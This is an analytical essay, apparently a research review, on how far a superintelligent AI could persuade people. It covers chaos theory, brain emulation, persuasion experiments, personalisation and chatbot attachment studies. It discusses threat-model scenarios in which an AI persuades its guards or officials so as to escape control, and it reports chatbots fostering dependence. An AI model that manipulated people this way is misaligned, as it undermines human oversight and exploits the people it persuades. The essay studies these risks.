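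AI Impacts describes one kind of story that chaos does rule out. An AI says something that makes its guard speak in a slightly different tone to the next person she meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that build the means to kill everyone. The plan requires an accurate forecast of every link in the chain, and some links will involve chaotic systems. Persuading someone to sign a document doesn't require such a chain.

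The odds in a chaotic system are often predictable even when the outcome isn't. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month, but they know how often it rains at that time of year. To estimate the odds of rain a few days ahead, they run a model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often it produces rain.

Unlimited computation would help here if the system already had a good emulation of Pohl. It could show the emulation the same message a million times, with small variations in its starting state, and count how often it signed. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the odds themselves can shift unpredictably, and that a brain may be such a system.

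AI Impacts suspects that general rules about how people behave would predict a person better than a detailed model of her neurons, just as climate records predict the weather more than about ten days ahead better than a weather model does. People learn many of these rules by imagining themselves in someone else's position, which works because their brains are alike. A superintelligence might have a very different mind, but it could still learn the rules by watching people. If AI Impacts is right, emulating Pohl would be a poor way to persuade her, and a superintelligence would presumably notice that and use the rules instead.

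#### Feedback can replace forecasts

Someone who can keep correcting a chaotic system doesn't need to forecast it far ahead. If a pinball player could watch the ball with a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back onto its path just as precisely after every bounce, the error would never get much larger than about half a millimetre.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* give real examples of controlling unstable systems. A tokamak confines extremely hot gas for nuclear fusion. The gas is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds if fast controllers didn't hold it in place. Engineers can also keep a pendulum balanced upside down by shaking its pivot rapidly, without measuring or predicting anything. One commenter concludes that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can partly replace one another.

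Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. His critics answer that scores can still be extremely high, so players can do well despite the limit on predicting the ball. The critics are right about pinball, because the goal is to score points.

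AI Impacts accepts that a chaotic system can be controlled if the controller acts faster than the uncertainty grows and its signals are of the same kind as the disturbances it has to correct. No supplier could meet these conditions for Pohl's individual neurons by sending her emails. But her opinion of the supplier probably changes over days or weeks, so a weekly call might be enough. If she says she likes the price but worries about late deliveries, the salesman can talk about deliveries without having foreseen the objection.

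A persuader who gets feedback therefore depends less on an accurate model of the person and more on the channel of communication. The salesman needs Pohl to keep answering his calls and to show how she really feels. If a guard reads one message and then makes an irreversible decision, an AI has no chance to adjust its approach, so it needs to predict her response in advance. Unlimited computation wouldn't help much in either case, because it can't make people reply sooner or more honestly.

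#### The argument would also apply to humans

People have travelled to the moon and built companies that last for generations, and con artists defraud individual victims without any model of their neurons. These examples count against the argument that a superintelligence can't carry out ambitious plans because plans need predictions and chaos is common. The same premises would imply that humans can't carry out such plans either.

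AI Impacts anticipates this objection and replies that the relevant parts of the brain are not always chaotic, that some chaotic processes have predictable statistics, and that people can understand one another because their brains are similar. These answers are reasonable, but each also leaves something a superintelligence can predict.

The objection defeats the broad argument that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless. Heninger and Johnson make the narrower claim that no amount of intelligence can overcome certain limits to prediction, and human achievements are compatible with such limits. The harder question is how far above human ability the limits lie. Chaos theory alone can't settle whether a persuader could do much better than any human before chaos became the main obstacle, or whether humans have already found most of what is predictable about one another.

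### What it would take to copy a brain

An AI that emulates its target would need a great deal of computation, though estimates of the amount vary enormously. AI Impacts summarises estimates for the human brain, most of them collected by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The last column of the table below compares them with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

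| What the estimate counts | Operations per second | Equivalent in Fugakus |
|---|---|---|
| The work that a retina does, scaled up to the whole brain | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | Less than one |
| Signals arriving at the synapses | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | Less than one |
| More complicated processes within each neuron | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> | Up to 25 |
| Proteins and other fine structures | About 10<sup>21</sup> | 2,500 |
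| The random motion of molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The lowest figures are estimates of what a machine would need to do the same work as a brain, not to copy a particular person. Most neuroscientists in an informal poll by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg thought that an emulation would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. If everything smaller than a neuron averages out, a few supercomputers might be enough. If molecular motion matters, the Fugaku supercomputer would need about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> years to reproduce one second of thought, and the result would still drift away from the original. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that for some brain processes the finer detail does not average out at any level, but they acknowledge that practically all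 neuroscientists believe a model without quantum mechanics would be enough to capture human behaviour.

#### The state of the art

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. According to Asimov Press, the model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Unlimited computation would remove that delay but would not correct the model's wiring, which the researchers had to estimate from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

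Simulations of other animals show how much depends on the data.

- The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known all the connections among them since 1986. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote that nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific behaviours.
- A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a complete wiring diagram to build a model whose activity roughly matched that of real flies as they tasted sugar, fed and groomed themselves. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems said that it had connected such a model to a virtual body. It published the code for the brain model, which others had already described, but not the new connection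 to the body.
- In late 2025, researchers used Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports. They built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is a model of a mouse's cortex in general and not a copy of one mouse's.

Zanichelli and colleagues find that simulations of mammal brains are now limited more by memory and by the speed of connections between chips than by processing power. They consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. No method has yet recorded every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Tracing the connections of one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first map of the roundworm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost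 $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Mapping a brain in this way also destroys it. Technicians chemically preserve the brain after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. With present methods, a supplier who wanted an emulation of Pohl would have to wait until after her death, when she could no longer sign anything.

Scanners that work on living people show far less detail. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. The review identifies measurement as the main barrier to copying one particular brain. Zhang's team expects future models to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about brains in general and scans of the individual. Such a model would fill the gaps in its data about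 Pohl with information about other people.

Others are more optimistic. The Asimov Press essay, by a co-author of the 2025 report, predicts that a human brain emulation will probably arrive within a few decades. A new Stanford project plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. A superintelligence might speed up such work by inventing better scanners. Its advantage would then come from new instruments, which it would have to build and use on the person.

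### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Some critics argue that a superintelligence with limited computation could do little more than humans can. They rely on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Finding the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every possibility requires comparing about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes, and each added city multiplies that number. The writer Ramez Naam argues that most interesting real-world problems are hard in a similar way, so large increases in computing power bring only small increases in ability.

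In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies to the critics by reconstructing their argument as a chain of premises: most of an intelligent agent's tasks are of this hard kind; such tasks can be solved only when they are small; the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones; and solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, with small consequences in the long run. He considers each premise doubtful or false.

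His most practical objection is that hardness results usually concern perfect answers to the worst cases. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Two agents can also face the same theoretical barrier and differ greatly in speed, because complexity theory ignores hardware speed and code quality by design. An agent can also buy more computers or change the problem. Warehouse owners, for example, mark the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people do.

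Gwern also argues that small advantages can add up. By his calculation, a chess program with a rating of 3358 would be expected to win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. It would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

The same reasoning applies to the search for words that would persuade Pohl. The supplier only needs a message that works, even if it isn't the best possible one, and thousands of different messages might work equally well. The AI could therefore largely do without the unlimited computation that some stories give it for this search. If no message would persuade her, even a complete search would fail.

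Gwern gives a strong reply to the claim that complexity makes powerful AI impossible, but he doesn't claim to show how much any particular ability would improve. He concludes that complexity theory proves only that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and that establishing a real limit would require a detailed study of the tasks, the data and the resources available.

His examples of small advantages with large effects also come mainly from contests, where being slightly better than a rival can win the whole prize. A supplier competing with another supplier, for example, may win the contract with a slightly better offer. But when a supplier has to overcome Pohl's own good reasons for refusing, rather than beat a rival, a message slightly better than any human could write may still leave her unconvinced.

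## How persuasive are AI systems now, and does knowing the person help?

An AI's chance of persuading someone like Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator, depends partly on how persuasive it is compared with a human. Researchers have compared existing AI systems with human persuaders and tested whether information about a person makes an AI more persuasive.

Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined published studies and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, so this average is a poor guide to how persuasive the newest models can be in a long exchange.

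### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested recent models against people with proven skill at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, and registered their plans for each before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

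| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament among 1,154 panel members | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. When the researchers estimated the skill of each layperson and debater separately, they found nobody who reliably beat the AI's average.

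The AI also changed more opponents' minds. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. However, participants only reported their views in a survey, so changing sides had no consequences for them.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to donate, a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, or an AI that did not mention donating. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the persuading AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing a hospital contract.

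### Where the AI's lead comes from

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from writing more and faster. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second.

In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. These debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. The restricted AI did no better than they did, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

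The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate ones accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

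These figures don't prove that the number of claims causes the effect, because nobody varied it alone. For example, restricting the AI also made it less enjoyable to talk to. Even if claims are the cause, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or more claims might make a participant more likely to hear the argument that matters to them.

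The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, a strategy they chose because of earlier experiments on what makes AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports those experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies that drew more on psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

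The AI's lead over experts is therefore not evidence of deep insight into individuals. Both the AI and the debaters could respond to what each participant wrote. In these experiments the AI made 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour, unlike an AI in a story, which may find the one sentence that works on a particular guard.

#### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy proposals rated them once more, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this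 second donation. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results.

Earlier work suggests that much of the fading happens quickly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

The fading matters less when agreement only has to last long enough for Pohl to sign or a guard to open a door. An AI that needed officials' support for months would probably have to keep talking to them, and it is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

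#### Who took part

The participants were paid volunteers in online studies. They gave the persuader several minutes of attention, which an unknown supplier writing to Pohl might never get. They also did not know their persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead might not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the experts in the study.

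All the conversations took place in text, which suits a language model. A human persuader might do better face to face. The researchers also stopped everyone from pasting text and kept human persuaders from typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they may have slowed the human persuaders down.

### What a file on the person adds

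An experiment can isolate the value of knowing a person by giving the same AI information about some participants and not others. The 2025 experiments did this in three ways:

- the AI received the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it;
- the researchers trained the AI on earlier conversations together with such information and nine further facts, such as age and party;
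- a second model used all this information to choose among the AI's possible replies.

In the Science version of their paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The third method is a small version of the search that Pohl's supplier would carry out. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, picked the draft with the highest prediction. Even without personal information, this added 2.32 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of freely available models. It added only 0.63 pp to the 9.8 pp effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

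Larger models were also more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.59 pp. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 pp because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. Both differences are much larger than the effect of personalisation.

#### A correction to a well-known result

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) make one of the most widely cited claims for personalisation. They had 900 Americans debate social and political issues for ten minutes with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

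GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without it. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). Human opponents did no better when they had the same information.

These results compare GPT-4 with people, so they do not show how much the information helped GPT-4. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but its confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the information may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

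GPT-4's advantage over people was also statistically unclear on the topics where Americans held the strongest opinions. Persuasion scenarios usually involve someone with a firm view, which is where the study provides the least evidence.

#### Other tests

Other results are mixed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss their experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographic details did not make the messages more persuasive. They warn against concluding that AI can't personalise effectively, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

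*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested written appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an inaccurate model of a person can make an appeal less effective than a generic one.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people talked to an AI assistant about a fictional situation on which they had no previous opinions. The assistant was less persuasive when it related its advice to a user's interests and background, and also when it used a warm tone. Combining personalization and warmth worked better than their separate effects would suggest. Knowing someone's hobbies is evidently not enough, because an AI must also be able to mention them without seeming intrusive or insincere.

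### Why the results differ

The two best-known studies appear to conflict mainly because one is much less precise than the other. Salvi and colleagues held only 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions, so their estimate is compatible with both a small benefit and a very large one. The 2025 experiments had tens of thousands of participants and could detect a difference of less than half a percentage point. If the two studies measured the same thing, the larger one should count for much more.

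The studies also tested different kinds of conversation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Information about the listener could be more useful there than in a long conversation where the AI has room for dozens of claims.

Suppose one claim in twenty about a supply contract would impress Pohl, and the AI doesn't know which. The chance that at least one of *n* claims impresses her is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Now suppose a good person model doubles the share of impressive claims to one in ten. The chances rise to 72% and 98%. The model adds 26 percentage points with 12 claims, but only 13 with 37. If claims work this way, an AI that can make many of them has less need to know the person.

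An AI can also learn about a person during the conversation, as the salesman did from his calls to Pohl. The experiments therefore measure how much advance knowledge adds to what the AI learns by talking to the participant. Advance knowledge probably helps more with a single message than with a conversation.

#### Two explanations for a small effect

Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages, and if the AI can tell which message suits whom. Suppose that half of all hospital buyers would move 10 pp after a message about price and 6 pp after one about delivery, and that the other half would do the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them 8 pp on average. If the AI picks the right message for a fraction *a* of the buyers, the average effect is

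10*a* + 6(1 − *a*) = 6 + 4*a*.

An AI that is right 60% of the time achieves 8.4 percentage points, 0.4 more than the single message. One that is always right achieves 10 points.

A measured gain of about 0.4 percentage points could therefore mean that people differ a good deal in which arguments persuade them, but the AI is bad at telling them apart. It could also mean that the AI is good at telling them apart but gains little because most people respond to the same arguments. A better model of each person would help only in the first case.

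The tests of digital twins give some support to the first explanation, because the twins were poor at telling participants apart. The persuasion experiments show that knowing a few facts about a person adds little, but none of them gave an AI anything like ten years of someone's messages, so they don't show how much a complete record would add.

An AI can also influence people without knowing anything unusual about them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI persuader. In some groups, a second AI joined as a fellow listener who was sceptical at first. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI announced that it was convinced, and most of all if they had chatted with it beforehand. They changed less when it stayed unconvinced. This method relies on people's general tendency to follow their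 peers.

### What happens over weeks

Stories in which an AI courts someone take place over months or years, so their plausibility depends on how repeated conversations affect people. Three large experiments have followed people who talked to chatbots for periods of five days to four weeks.

#### Warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly changed a model's internal activity to adjust how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. The resulting versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, talked about its supposed feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

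People at first found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants grew more attached, as measured by how sad they said they felt when their conversations ended. Over the month, this rating was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

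The experiment gives some support to stories about courtship, because it shows that an AI's behaviour can cause attachment. But the AI didn't need to tailor its approach to each person, since everyone in a group got the same degree of warmth. Moderate warmth also worked better than the highest level.

Attachment to a chatbot also doesn't mean that a person will do what it asks. Nobody asked the participants to act against their own interests. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language or personality of chatbots that asked for donations. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change what they gave.

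#### Memory

Half of Kirk's participants talked to a model that could read their earlier conversations. This access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied memory and personal information more directly. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered previous conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality, and the third's had no information about the participant in advance.

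Participants could tell that the first two were personalised, but they felt no closer to them than to the third. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from them in a test of over-reliance. Over days of repeated contact, people in every group came to feel closer to the AI and find it more competent, whether or not it knew anything about them.

After the first conversation, people with a personalised AI were less willing to take its advice than people with a non-personalised one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for an AI to act as if it knew them. The AI with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. By the fifth day, the gap had mostly closed.

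The rate at which people revealed personal details did seem to rise faster with the AI that remembered them, although they didn't report being more open. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, an AI with a memory would gradually get better material for a model of the person over a longer relationship, much as the assistant does in *The Gentle Romance*.

#### Heavy use

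In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use is better or worse than none.

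The factors the researchers did control had small effects, and these don't fit the idea that intimacy is what makes people dependent. At equal levels of use, people who talked about personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and their average dependence after the first week was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

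### Attachment by design, by accident and by choice

The people in these experiments had agreed to use a chatbot for research. People outside the laboratory become attached to chatbots for different reasons, and not all of those reasons support a scenario in which an AI sets out to win someone over.

Some companies build chatbots to encourage relationships with their users. Fang and colleagues report that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. They also cite research on users who became dependent on the companion app Replika. These users often came to see the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to look after, which sometimes harmed their mental health. Other studies, mostly short ones, have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. In all these cases, the product is meant to provide a relationship, not to get the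 user to do something else.

Attachment can also be an unintended side effect of training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that people like warmth most at the beginning. Training on such ratings could make models friendlier than people would want in the long run. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior, with an increase of almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. This trend fits their explanation, but it would also appear if developers had deliberately made their products friendlier.

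The Google DeepMind team saw a smaller accident of this kind in a pilot study. Their model sometimes heightened the emotional tone of conversations, and they had to rewrite its instructions to stop it. Blake Lemoine also came to believe that LaMDA was sentient without anyone intending it.

Many people seek out AI for companionship. In Kirk's sample of British adults, 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used a system made for companionship.

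In a 2023 online post, one user described becoming emotionally attached to an AI character while knowing all along that it was software. The user had set up the character, called Charlotte, on Character.AI as an AI that would be the perfect girlfriend, and expected an amusing but poor imitation. Instead, they talked about free will and personal identity, subjects the user normally discussed with only a few friends. This is one person's testimony, so it doesn't show how common the experience is, and nobody can check how much the user's memory or enthusiasm affected the account.

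The account does suggest how a weak system can have a strong effect. When Charlotte's reply made no sense, the user often generated several others and continued with the best one. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a trained model had to predict which of 12 replies a participant would find most convincing. Charlotte's user wanted the conversation to work and chose the appealing replies directly, so the AI needed no model of the user.

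The most serious cases involve deaths. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and reports of people in distress after a companion chatbot was changed or went offline. Courts may or may not accept the allegations in these lawsuits. Even a proven case would show only that a chatbot can contribute to a death, not how often this happens.

Rare cases are also likely when enough people use a product. Companion services together have hundreds of millions of users. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in a million, there would be 200 crises among 200 million users. That would be a serious public health problem, but it would not show that an AI could cause a crisis in a person of its choosing, because the other 999,999 in every million would have used the same chatbot without one.

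## How far beyond human persuasion could a superintelligence go, and how far would a catastrophe need?

Existing AI systems beat elite debaters by a few percentage points in short text conversations about policy. In stories about superintelligence, the lead is usually far larger, and people who disagree about whether such a lead is possible often have different feats in mind. One sceptic in an online discussion changed their mind after learning that believers also counted blackmail, bribery and drugs as superpersuasion. Bribery and drugs are not persuasion in the sense used here, and blackmail is at best a borderline case.

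### Five levels of persuasion

A scale from the same online debate helps clarify what each side is claiming. The last column applies it to Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator.

| Level | What the AI can do | What it could get from Pohl |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | A contract she already wanted |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at a local car dealership | A contract she has no strong reason to refuse |
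| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, who gave their followers new goals | Her resignation, so that she can work for the AI's cause |
| 4a. Leader of many | Do the same with a great many people at once, using different arguments for each | Her resignation and those of many colleagues |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands | A contract that she knows will ruin the hospital |
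| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of | Any movement, on hearing a certain noise |

Superpersuasion begins at level 4, which has two halves. An AI at 4a may be no better than a great human leader at persuading any one person, but it can hold millions of separate conversations in pursuit of one aim. An AI at 4b must be able to influence a single person more than any human could.

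The scale's author would be surprised by anything above 4a. The economist Bryan Caplan is sure that the top of the scale is out of reach. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. Heninger and Johnson reject level 5, arguing that chaos in the brain rules out complete control.

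Bostrom's social manipulation superpower must exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so it belongs at 4a or higher. CelestAI in *Friendship Is Optimal* is at 4a because it wins over nearly everyone through separate conversations but fails with the last man. A story requires 4b if its AI uses words alone to persuade a guard who has firmly resolved to say no.

In the experiments with debaters, current AI performed above level 2 at one task, changing people's opinions about a policy in 15 minutes. The experiments didn't test level 3, where people change what they live for.

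### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Caplan chose an extreme act and a message of only ten words, so even if he is right about that case, he could be wrong about what a year of conversation could do. He also argued more generally, when discussing weapons, that producing anything usually takes several inputs, and that a surplus of one, such as perfect blueprints for a nuclear bomb, can't make up for a lack of another, such as plutonium.

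Persuasion often also depends on what the persuader can offer and on their relationship with the listener. An employer can offer a salary, and a car salesman can offer a test drive. A mother who asks for flowers on Mother's Day is persuasive partly because her children know she will be sad if none arrive, whereas someone who is tired of a chatbot can close the laptop. An AI in an isolated computer has no money, status or shared history to draw on. This is a stronger objection to scenarios in which an isolated AI persuades its guards than to scenarios in which the AI is already in use. An AI that runs a company's accounts well has something to offer, and people who depend on its advice have a reason to keep listening.

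The channel also limits what the AI can find out. Two computers can show identical screens even if one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack written for one will usually fail on the other. An AI that knows Pohl only from her emails is like an attacker who sees only the screen. It can try what works on most people, such as offering a large sum of money, but an overwhelming message tailored to her would have to exploit details it cannot see.

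Hypnosis is the nearest human example of level 4b, but it is weak evidence that a superintelligence could reach that level. It works on suggestible people who are ready for it, and by most accounts it can't make them harm themselves or others. Some researchers doubt that it is anything more than people going along with the hypnotist.

Sceptics also think that history's great persuaders owed much of their success to circumstances. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in one country, and nobody has done so in several different societies. Rasputin had great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but the Tsarina was isolated and both believed he could heal their son. Other people saw his influence and murdered him. If circumstances explain most of this success, a superintelligence can't produce it at will.

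Believers answer that Lenin had written down his plans long before but failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could also wait for a crisis. That is a good reply if the AI can be patient and has many possible allies, but not if it has to persuade a particular guard within a few hours.

Sceptics also argue from evolution. Our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended partly on persuading others and not being fooled, so natural selection had a long time to improve both abilities. It did much less for higher mathematics, so machines might overtake us sooner there. But long selection doesn't show that humans are close to a limit. Natural selection improved running for millions of years, yet cars are faster because they have wheels and engines. The sceptics' argument similarly fails if an AI has means of persuasion that our ancestors lacked.

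### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

An AI does have such means. No human persuader is an expert on everything, but a superintelligence could talk to Pohl about hospital procurement and then about her mother's illness, with a specialist's knowledge of both. It would not get tired or lose its temper. Most people also spend very little of their lives practising persuasion, while an AI could practise on millions of people.

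*My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on LessWrong, describes frontier AI as not yet superhuman at persuasion, but predicts that an AI trained on a large population of real users, for example to sell products on commission, would become a super-persuader. The users have to be real because an AI trained on simulated ones can learn to exploit quirks of the simulation that humans don't share.

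Such training would probably make an AI more persuasive, though nobody knows by how much. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, training a model to pick the best reply raised its persuasive effect by at most 2.3 percentage points. Training on sales is also an imperfect way to teach persuasion. Sceptics claim that, above a fairly low standard of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. An AI rewarded for sales might learn to do the same, and become very good at avoiding unlikely buyers like Pohl rather than at persuading them.

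An AI could also tailor its message, talking to every voter in private and agreeing with each of them in detail. A politician addressing a crowd has to say the same words to everyone, and often stays vague so that each listener can hear agreement. How much tailoring adds depends on how much people differ in what persuades them. If a hundred or so profiles cover most of those differences, advertisers and political campaigns already get much of the benefit. The small effects of personalisation in experiments so far are consistent with that.

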